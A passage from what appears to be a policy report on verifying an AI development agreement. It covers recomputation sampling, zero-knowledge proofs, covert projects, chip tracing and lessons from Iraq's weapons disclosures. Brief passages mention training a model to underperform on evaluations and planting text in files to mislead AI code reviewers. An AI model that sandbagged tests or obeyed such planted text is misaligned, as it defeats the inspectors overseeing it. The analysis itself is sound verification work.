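They need to repeat only a small part of the run. If they check each computation with probability *s*, their chance of catching at least one of *n* false entries is

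1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *s* at 0.1 per cent, the chance of catching at least one false entry is about 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them and 99 per cent if there are 5,000, however long the log is. If the declared run has a million steps, inspectors would repeat about 1,000 of them. A company that falsified 10,000 steps would almost certainly be caught, while one that falsified 100 would have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. But 100 steps amount to 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is below the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any monitoring.

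Inspectors could instead make a fixed number of checks, as in the earlier example of 300 logged computations. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of entries are false, however long the log is. But the longer the log, the more false entries that percentage allows. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips serves about 17 billion requests a day, 0.1 per cent of which is 17 million.

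The formula also assumes that every check of a false entry exposes it. If recomputation exposed only half of the false entries checked, the chance of catching a company with 1,000 false entries would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. The agreement has to limit how much computing a single entry may contain. Otherwise a company could put a month of forbidden work into one false entry, which inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of checking.

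Comparing the results is difficult because two honest runs of the same code can give slightly different answers. Chips round numbers off as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. If inspectors tolerate these differences, the company can hide some information in them. Software that fixes the order avoids the problem but runs more slowly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The online assessment left the size of the slowdown open until a commenter pointed out that two developers, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already use reproducible software for production training. Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5 per cent, and DeepSeek describes it as minimal.

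Cankaya would rather let companies record details such as how many requests each chip processed together, so that the checking machine can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model. A commenter on the online version of that paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, objected that one demonstration is far from a working regime. Every library, compiler and data pipeline has to be reproducible at the same time, and any software update can break that reproducibility without anyone noticing. The objection is serious for research data centres, where people constantly try new code. An agreement might have to require exact reproduction only for large runs and accept looser statistical checks on small experiments.

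### Whose machine does the checking

If the inspectors supply the machine, they can be sure which program it runs. The online assessment describes a hypothetical checking cluster with 1 per cent of the data centre's compute. The cluster works a tenth as efficiently because it has to run software written for other chips, so it could recheck about 0.1 per cent of the computations, the same rate as in the example above.

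The drawback of recomputation is that the inspectors' machine handles the company's secrets. Physical isolation might limit leaks to about a kilobit per second, at which rate a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years to leak. But an algorithm may be short enough to fit on a page, so it could still leak quickly. Full disclosure helps recomputation most here, because inspectors cannot steal an algorithm that is already public. Customers' conversations and withheld data would still need protection.

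If the company supplies the machine, it keeps its secrets, but the inspectors cannot see what the machine is running. They can check only that its inputs and outputs match the recorded traffic, and that each calculation stays within agreed limits on data and computing. Reuter and colleagues propose limits high enough for inference but too low for training. One of them explained that a very long inference request needs about 2 megabytes of input, whereas repeating one training step of a large recent model needs 10 to 20 terabytes of stored weights and other data. The approach suits inference data centres but is of little use where training is allowed and inspectors need to know what kind of training took place.

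Cankaya's design combines the two. A small, simple device that the inspectors trust sends the inputs to a fast machine that they do not trust, withholds the company's claimed result, and then compares that result with the machine's output. Because the fast machine never receives the claimed result, nobody can program it to simply repeat that result.

Cryptography may eventually make special checking machines unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that a particular model produced a recorded output while keeping the model's weights secret. But in the assessment's tests on tiny models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation.

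The author argued that sampling would make even this practical. A data centre that set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs could prove one output token in every billion, so a cheat could expect to be caught after about a billion false tokens. The Plan A contributor replied that, according to specialists, each proof may also have to cover all the preceding text, which could take another 10,000 times more compute. The author disagreed, because a proof could start from intermediate results that the company had already committed to, but found a mistake in the original assessment while replying. A cheat could pass tens of terabytes out of a rack before being caught, rather than a few gigabytes. That is still only enough for a few dozen full updates to a trillion-parameter model, so the author may be right that the risk is tolerable. However, governments should be wary of relying on this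 estimate, because it changed by a factor of 10,000 during a discussion in a comment thread.

Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion from a published system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 only produced proofs, a day without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests had broken the rules.

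Proofs about training are less advanced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run, not counting the proofs themselves. They also estimate that a usable demonstration is about three years away. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, although frontier developers increasingly depend on it.

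| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness | What full disclosure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation on a machine the inspectors trust | The exact program, data and result | The machine may leak the owner's secrets | Algorithms no longer need protecting |
| Recomputation on a machine the owner trusts | Whether inputs, outputs and computing stay within limits | Inspectors cannot see which program ran | Inspectors can read the declared code, but not confirm that it ran |
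| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed program gave the recorded result | Proofs take about a million times as long as the computation | Proofs are needed mainly for weights, private data and exempt sites |

Some chips also have trusted execution environments, sealed areas that can report which code they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that such chips cannot yet support detailed checks unless the inspector sees the customer's code or data. Full disclosure would supply the code, but China would still have to decide whether to trust an American chip's report.

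Estimates of when all this could be ready vary. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the technical checks until there is substantial further research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's technology would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Pilots should narrow the range of timelines. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a recomputation system the firm is building on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test cluster where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes.

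### Reading the code

Even a perfect recomputation shows only that the declared code ran, and someone still has to decide whether the agreement allows that code. This is fairly easy in an inference data centre, because inspectors can compare the program and the weights with an approved list. It is harder in a research data centre, where researchers try out programs that nobody has approved yet.

Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way, such as training a model. Inspectors can still check programs if they accept some false alarms or require companies to write in a restricted programming language. The online assessment says that telling training from inference in this way is probably feasible, but reports finding no worked-out proposal.

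Recognising a particular forbidden method is harder still. Suppose the two governments ban continual learning, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A company then publishes code for a model whose weights never change during use, but which writes notes to a large memory and consults them later. Reviewers can read every line and still disagree about whether this is the banned technique. One commenter on the assessment expected companies to stretch the meaning of "inference" until it included ordinary training. Full disclosure helps reviewers a great deal against a company that hides what it is doing, but much less when the company is open about its method and the rule is vague, or when the method is so new that nobody yet understands what it can do.

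Since AI agents now write much of the code, other AI systems will probably have to do most of the reading. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from the AI model Claude. It examines records of a chip's activity and gives a verdict, its confidence and the supporting evidence. In a demonstration, it distinguished training from inference using measurements such as power and temperature, which is simpler than judging unfamiliar research code. Another system lets an AI auditor read private files but limits its answer to true, false, unsure or error. If the code were public, the auditor wouldn't need this limit and could explain its reasoning for others to challenge.

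AI reviewers have their own weakness, because a file can contain text written to mislead them. Each government would also want to choose its own reviewer. Cankaya suggests keeping the records so that inspectors can re-examine them later with better software. A company that fooled one reviewer would then still risk being caught by a later one.

### Testing the finished model

After training ends, inspectors can check whether a model is more capable than its declared training history would explain. Full disclosure would make this check much better than it is today, because analysts could use the results of many training runs to estimate how well a model with a given amount of compute, data and known methods should perform. They could also train small versions of the model from the published recipe and extrapolate the results to full size. If the declared model did far better than expected,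 the company might have used an unreported method or data generated by a more capable hidden model.

The inspectors have to be sure they are testing the right model. MIRI suggests running tests in trusted execution environments that confirm the weights match those from training or deployment, which would expose an attempt to substitute a weaker model. Hashes of the final weights could serve the same purpose. Neither method would help if the company had trained the model to do badly on the tests.

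MIRI also warns that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A surprising score is a reason to recheck the data and code, but it doesn't prove cheating, because forecasts of a new model's performance have wide margins of error and an honest company may have found a good idea. A normal score proves very little, because a party with a better model elsewhere has no need to improve the declared one.

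### What public readers add

Most of these checks need access to the data centre, but outsiders can find other kinds of error. Engineers who have run large clusters know how often chips fail, and would be suspicious of a 68-day run on 16,384 chips with no interruptions. A rival company could test a published method on its own problems and report if it does not work as described.

Public readers may miss false entries because they choose what to read. Suppose a log has a million entries, 1,000 of them false, and 1,000 reviewers each check one entry. If they choose at random and independently, they check about 0.1 per cent of the log and have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If they all check the same entry, their chance is about 0.1 per cent. Real readers would mostly check entries about famous models and surprising results, and a company with something to hide would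 make sure that those entries were accurate.

AI systems can help reviewers cover far more of the record, but they also produce much of the material that needs reviewing. A company could hide an awkward experiment among millions of genuine but pointless ones without lying. If most reviewers use the same few AI models, they will also tend to miss the same things. An agreement could reduce these problems by paying independent groups to examine randomly assigned parts of the record with different tools. Inspectors would still need to check a random sample themselves, because governments can't count on volunteers to read the dull parts.

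## Searching for research that was not disclosed

Every check described so far starts from the disclosed record, so none of them would reveal a separate team that works somewhere else and reports nothing. Finding that team takes evidence from outside the record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for finding or preventing forbidden AI research, from whistleblowers to sting operations. Scher assumes that governments have banned some research, whereas full disclosure would leave most research legal but make it an offence to hide it. Most of the mechanisms would work in either case. But Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Full disclosure would not cause such a fall, so inspectors would have to pick out a covert team from a large and still active profession.

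### What a hidden project leaves behind

Making enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons takes specialised plants and leaves radioactive traces. Scher points out that in AI, only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles. Half a million would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, the output of a fair-sized power station. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal a site that large, unless its owner split the chips among many buildings or had a private source of power. The AI Futures Project's own scenario puts a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam.

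A search may also turn up researchers' notes, since research is difficult to do without writing down ideas and results. A secret project would have to recruit staff, pay them and perhaps rent chips, all of which may show up in financial records. If full disclosure included who was working on what, other researchers might notice when a prominent colleague stopped appearing in the record. That would be a reason to ask where the colleague had gone, but only weak evidence of hidden research, because people also retire, fall ill and change fields.

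### How few chips an experiment needs

Some AI research needs very little compute. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developing about half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. At the efficiency assumed in the previous section, eight H100s would perform that many operations in under four days. Scher regards clusters of this size as effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

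A Machine Intelligence Research Institute post on covert projects, apparently drawing on the same study, reports that about two-thirds of the innovations used fewer than 16 H100s and about two-thirds used fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limits at these levels. Even if its chip controls worked perfectly, they would have stopped only about a third of the innovations.

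However, counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major advance. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who report that many ideas work well in small tests but scale poorly, so developers need larger experiments to tell which are promising. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most consequential innovations gave different benefits at small and large training scales.

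These findings are compatible, because a team with eight chips could collect a long list of promising ideas without knowing which of them would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need many more chips or time on someone else's. It could also wait for other developers to publish the results of large tests, which is one way disclosure helps a covert project. Participants in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion disagreed about how much large-scale testing such a list would need, and Scher says no public evidence settles the question.

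Negotiators should therefore assume that small experiments will go undetected, and focus the search on the compute needed to test ideas at scale and train large models.

### Tracing the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production and watch the disposal of defective parts. They would need the same access to China's growing domestic chip industry.

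To find chips already sold, Plan A would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and then trace the remaining chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Those records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers try to hide the connection between the recorded buyer and the real user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

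Smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could count them. Their owners would be more willing to declare them if the agreement promised not to punish the original purchase. American officials may dislike forgiving breaches of their export controls, but prosecuting owners would discourage them from declaring the chips that inspectors most need to find.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips they are looking for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats China's total as an open question and tries to estimate it by adding up the chips China could have obtained and by working back from what its AI models require. Suppose inspectors believe that a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and find that many. If the country actually has 2.5 million, they will have missed a fifth of its compute without knowing it.

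### How much compute could stay hidden

Plan A's figures for hidden compute seem inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things. One is an estimate that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent unfound. The project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, so 0.1 per cent is the optimistic end of the range. A participant in the launch discussion also quotes the plan as claiming "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified", which leaves the same 0.1 per cent but describes how well the verification works.

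The plan's storyline uses a different figure for a Chinese covert project. In the AI Futures Project launch discussion, one author said the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The table converts all the estimates to that world total.

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that a search would miss | 1.5% | 3 million |
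| Successful diversion, upper end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Median for a covert project, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Covert project in the plan's storyline | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Successful diversion, lower end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The storyline's project is a reasonable middle case, at two and a half times the size of the optimistic estimate and a sixth of what the 98.5 per cent figure would allow. Anyone judging whether the agreement would hold should also test it against a covert project with 3 million H100-equivalents.

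Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 per cent both to all existing chips and to China's alone, but the two imply different amounts of hidden compute. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, 1.5 per cent of its chips would come to 300,000 H100-equivalents. To hide 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, China would have to conceal 15 per cent of its own, which would be much harder.

The post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its own agreement. Even 10,000 would be plenty for small experiments, but the number matters a lot for large training runs. The run in the previous section took 68 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same efficiency, it would take nearly four months on 10,000 and a little over two days on 500,000.

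The AI Futures Project answers that open developers would have 200 times the compute of the covert project, because about half of the 200 million would go to AI research. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace. This is reassuring if the danger is falling behind a rival, but less so if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous regardless of who else has one.

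Hidden chips also wear out, and a covert project could not easily replace them once inspectors were watching the factories. A participant in the launch discussion believed that most would break after about five years of use. In its post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expects the unmonitored stock to shrink, but it knows of no good estimate of how fast. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, about 164,000 of 500,000 would still work after five years, though better algorithms could make up for some of the loss.

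Governments could try to measure the remaining danger by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a covert project might have. The post expresses mixed views on this idea, which sometimes seems like ordinary security testing and sometimes like taking a serious risk to pursue a threat that may not exist. Under full disclosure, analysts could make a rougher estimate from published training runs without building anything new.

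### People who might talk

A covert project with hundreds of thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and officials as well as researchers. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect such a project. Both are well established, and governments could use them without new technology.

Scher would give whistleblowers secure, anonymous channels and strong incentives. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That scheme suits cases where a company breaks the rules, but when a government runs the covert project there may be no penalty to share, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably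 matter more than money to an engineer whose government would treat the report as treason.

Leaders could help by telling officials to report covert work even if a superior had ordered it. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could expose a project started by a general or a ministry acting alone, but it would do little about one that the leader had secretly approved.

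Intelligence agencies can look for suspicious hiring, chip rentals and communications among people and organisations they already suspect, but their job is harder when they have no suspects. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means of verification, and prohibited interference with them. An AI agreement could include the same rule, but satellites will not spot a small research group in an office. One participant in the launch discussion put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 per cent, assuming the world had already dismantled its chip factories. The plan considers detection very likely for a project of 500,000 chips, but with less confidence than it has in its other safeguards, and nobody has yet been able to test either estimate.

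At present, fairly few people are worth watching. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Its author guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. A commenter asked what would stop a drug cartel from hiring some of these researchers. The author replied that few people have the know-how, that governments would try to keep chips from cartels, and that social pressure would deter many researchers from joining. These are good answers about a cartel, but they are much weaker for a large state, which can train new researchers and order experienced ones to take part.

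### Interviews and lie detection

Inspectors could question the people most likely to know of a covert project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a researcher who knew of a covert project would then have to reveal it in front of the government that was hiding it, so the agreement should also provide some private way to follow up.

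Lie detectors would help only if they were much better than they are now. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, yet scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even with a fairly good test, most of the people flagged could be innocent. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on a covert project, and the test catches 80 per cent of liars while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 40 members of the project and 995 innocent researchers. Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to investigate, but not as proof of a breach.

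The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve this technology a great deal. One of the plan's authors explained that governments in the scenario are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI use without invading privacy. In another reply in the same discussion, the project put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that had paused AI at the level of top human experts, and said that the plan's merits did not depend on them. Even if that is right, some of the scenario's confidence in 2040 that disclosure is complete does depend on them, and an agreement signed today would have to work without them.

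### Inspecting a suspected site

If a tip or a satellite image points to a building, inspectors need a right to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. Scher proposes something similar for AI, perhaps with warrants from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to accept. Inspectors could then search computers and files as well as buildings.

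Challenge inspections depend on the other methods to identify which site to inspect. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing may also look foolish or hostile, which could be one reason why no country has used its power to demand one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of inspections every year, including some at sites chosen at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

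Inspections would work far better against large amounts of compute than against small experiments. If an operator emptied a hall of 4,000 chips overnight, there is a good chance that somebody would notice. The files from an experiment on a single server can be deleted in minutes, and inspectors may find only ordinary hardware with blank disks. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, keeping 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored would not itself be a breach, so inspectors would have to show what the chips had been running.

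### Methods with no known history

A group with good ideas but few chips may be tempted to train its model in monitored data centres, which hold most of the compute. Inspectors there can review training code for methods that nobody has reported. Scher counts this review among the most valuable mechanisms, because it could stop covert projects from using monitored chips to scale up their discoveries.

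The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a possible review in which anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would have to submit all the code. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would compare the code with a list of approved techniques, which would initially include all the major known ones. Any technique in the code that was not on the list would be evidence of forbidden research. This approach suits an agreement that has halted frontier research, since the list should hardly change.

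Under full disclosure, companies would still invent new methods legally, so a new method alone would not prove that a company had hidden research. Reviewers would need to find out where the method came from, and they could use a full disclosed record to do so. Suppose a company submits code for a large run that routes data through the network in an unusual way, already tuned to work at that size. If the company developed the method openly, reviewers should find early trials, failed versions and medium-sized runs that helped settle the details. If the method first appears fully developed, the company would need to explain where it came from. Published papers would be much less useful for this check, because they usually leave out failures and the dates of individual experiments.

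The company might have an innocent explanation, such as finding the method in an old paper or making a lucky guess. A dishonest company could also invent a research history for the method by repeating a few small experiments on declared chips, which would take very little compute. Under total research transparency it would then have published the method, so its rivals could copy it even if the review failed to prove a breach.

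Data is harder to review than code. A covert group could contribute a better dataset instead of a new algorithm, and Scher acknowledges that negotiators may struggle even to define an improvement in data. Reviewers could look for signs of covert work, such as large amounts of AI-written text from an unknown source.

The review covers only monitored chips, so it mainly defends against companies, academics and small groups. A state with 500,000 hidden chips could train its models on those and never submit any code.

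### When AI systems do the research

Much of this search relies on people, and AI systems are taking over more of their work. Scher reports that frontier AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, and expects AI systems to do substantially more of it within several years. By the time an agreement takes effect, they may do a large share of AI research, or all of it. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, especially small models that run on consumer hardware.

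According to Scher, people are still important to AI research, and few have the skills to advance the frontier. A covert project that started today would need skilled staff, but a later one might need far fewer.

A smaller staff makes a leak less likely. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 86 per cent with 1,000 people and about 10 per cent with 50. Nobody knows the true rate, and the chance with 50 people could be lower because a government would choose its most loyal staff. Interviews and financial intelligence would also be less effective, because there would be fewer people to question and fewer salaries to trace.

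Scher argues that once AI becomes good enough at research, a project will need only compute. But it will also need a capable model to run on that compute. Security at AI companies might keep a small group from getting such a model's weights, but Scher doubts that it would stop a well-resourced state. The United States and China also both have capable domestic models.

Replacing researchers with AI could also make a project's electricity use easier to see, because the agents need chips. Suppose each researcher directs agents that keep 40 H100s busy around the clock. A project with 100 researchers would then need 4,000 chips for its agents alone. A site with that many chips might be large enough for inspectors to find, even if the individual experiments were tiny. The real number could be much smaller, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips, according to Scher.

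A project without enough chips might send its research questions to an ordinary AI service instead. Providers already run automated classifiers to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier checks every request would be difficult, and zero data retention makes it harder. Plan A would restrict full zero data retention to models behind the frontier, which would limit but not eliminate the help a covert project could get.

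Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inside a research data centre, inspectors could read everything an agent wrote, while few researchers would accept the same treatment. This advantage helps only where inspectors already have access.

Both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project prefer an agreement to start early, partly for these reasons. One of Plan A's authors wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had automated most AI research. Governments that reach an agreement late should put more of their inspection budget into finding chips and electricity use, and expect less from whistleblowers.

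## What happened when states had to disclose whole weapons programmes

No government has had to disclose all its frontier AI research, but three have had to account for entire weapons programmes. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal everything. South Africa revealed its nuclear bombs voluntarily, after taking them apart. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, submitted declarations under a treaty that the Soviet programme violated. Iraq's case is especially useful because verification failed there in two ways. Inspectors took four years to expose its biological weapons programme, and in 2003 they could not confirm that the weapons had gone.

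### Iraq's changing account

The Security Council required Iraq to provide a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its prohibited weapons. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check the disclosure and supervise the destruction of the weapons. According to UNSCOM (1999), Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit what it disclosed so that it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities. Iraq's account of its biological programme kept changing.

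| Date | What Iraq declared |
|---|---|
| May 1992 | A very small defensive research programme |
| March 1995 | The same, with ten staff, ending in autumn 1990 |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme that made large quantities of two agents, but no weapons |
| 4 August 1995 | The same, in a written disclosure |
| 17 August 1995 | The 4 August disclosure is invalid; Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
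| September 1997 | A revised disclosure, which outside experts judged incomplete |
| December 2002 | About 12,000 pages on all its weapons programmes, mostly reprinted, with nothing prohibited remaining |

For several years UNSCOM's inspectors had little idea how much they were missing. CBW Events, a chronology, describes a 1994 inspection report which concluded that UNSCOM knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities. Iraq described Al Hakam, its main plant for making anthrax and botulinum toxin, as an animal-feed factory. By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras there, but they could show only what the plant was doing at the time, not what Iraq had built it for.

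### What the growth media revealed

The inspectors' best early evidence came from purchase records. UNSCOM (1996) describes its method as a material balance, which compares what a country imported or produced with what it used or destroyed and requires an explanation for any difference.

UNSCOM applied this method to growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. According to UNSCOM (1995), Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, although by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. That was almost two centuries' supply of a product the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack soon spoils.

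Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. UNSCOM could find only 22 tonnes, and Iraq said that the other 17 had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war. Iraq's account implied that all 17 tonnes had gone to regions with riots. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. Foreign companies supplied further evidence, and one confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains well suited to weapons. Iraq flatly denied this.

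From all this, UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and had used some of the materials. The missing growth media showed that Iraq's declaration was false and roughly how much agent it could have grown, but not whether it had put any of that agent into bombs.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Iraq first admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July 1995, five weeks before its best-known defector left the country. It probably did so in large part because of the inspectors' evidence, though it had also tied the admission to progress towards lifting economic sanctions. It still denied having filled any weapons.

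General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in early August. Within days Iraq blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back, and on 17 August it admitted to the filled bombs and warheads. UNSCOM did not interview Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq made its largest admission before he had told the inspectors anything, presumably because it expected him to talk.

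On 20 August an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). Iraq had claimed to have destroyed all such papers. The new evidence also discredited Iraq's other declarations. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as laboratory-scale production that lasted from April 1987 to September 1988, but UNSCOM now concluded that the work had run from May 1985 to December 1990 and had reached industrial scale.

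Even these papers did not resolve the questions about Iraq's biological weapons programme. In March 1998 experts from 13 countries met Iraqi officials in Vienna to examine the 1997 disclosure. UNSCOM (1998) reports that Iraq had calculated some production figures from the amount of agent needed to fill its weapons. Figures calculated this way will always match the declared weapons, so the match does not help verify the disclosure. The experts had no confidence that Iraq had eliminated its stocks.

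### Weapons that were no longer there

Iraq had probably destroyed them. Kamel said in 1995 that it had, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, but Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM at the time, told the BBC that he had not believed this. After the US-led invasion in 2003, an American-led search team called the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq "appears to have destroyed" its biological weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, though Iraq continued some research until 1996, according to the Arms Control Association.

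Iraq had made its own claim almost impossible to check. The Security Council required it to destroy the weapons under international supervision, but Iraq destroyed them in secret. It said the order was oral, and no Iraqi representative could remember the exact date. Workers blew up and burned the bombs, and poured treated agent from Al Hakam into a septic tank before dumping it. UNSCOM later found live anthrax at the dump site, but could not tell how much Iraq had dumped there, or when.

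Iraq had also overstated how many missiles it had destroyed, to help hide that it was making its own engines. It claimed 89 when it had destroyed only 83. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt its other destruction claims.

A second UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, returned in November 2002 and had to work with these gaps. Its anthrax estimate shows how careful reasoning from a poor record can go wrong. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) cites information that Iraq had about 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared, most likely all anthrax. Two plants could have made about that much in the first two weeks of 1991 with about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk agent, including about 10,000 litres of anthrax, away from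 Al Hakam during the war. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought this back to a site that inspectors might visit at any moment. UNMOVIC therefore concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

Each step was reasonable, and Iraq may well have made more anthrax than it declared. But the conclusion that a stock might remain seems to have been wrong. A gap in a material balance shows that an account is incomplete, but not that the missing material still exists. The gap in 1995 had pointed to a real weapons programme. The one in 2003 mostly reflected secret destruction and missing records, but the inspectors could not easily have told the difference.

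Access to sites did not help inspectors much in Iraq. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003), who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had given inspectors access to every site they wanted to see, promptly in all cases but one. He wanted evidence as well as access. Iraq's 2002 declaration contained little on long-standing questions, and Iraq had left out a table showing an import of 650 kilograms of growth media, then renumbered the pages. In February 2003, Iraq suggested using advanced technology to investigate a dump site. Blix replied in March that even a good measurement would not establish how much Iraq had originally made, according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*.

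The Iraq Survey Group had far more freedom than UNMOVIC because the government it was investigating had fallen. The Iraq Inquiry found that the group still lacked the evidence to document that Iraq's banned weapons had been completely destroyed. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, judged that no stocks remained but told the US Senate he could not entirely rule out that some did. There is little reason to expect inspectors under an AI agreement to do better.

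### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It stopped production in 1989, dismantled the devices and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work. The inventory it gave the IAEA that October did not mention the devices. President F. W. de Klerk did not announce that they had existed until 24 March 1993.

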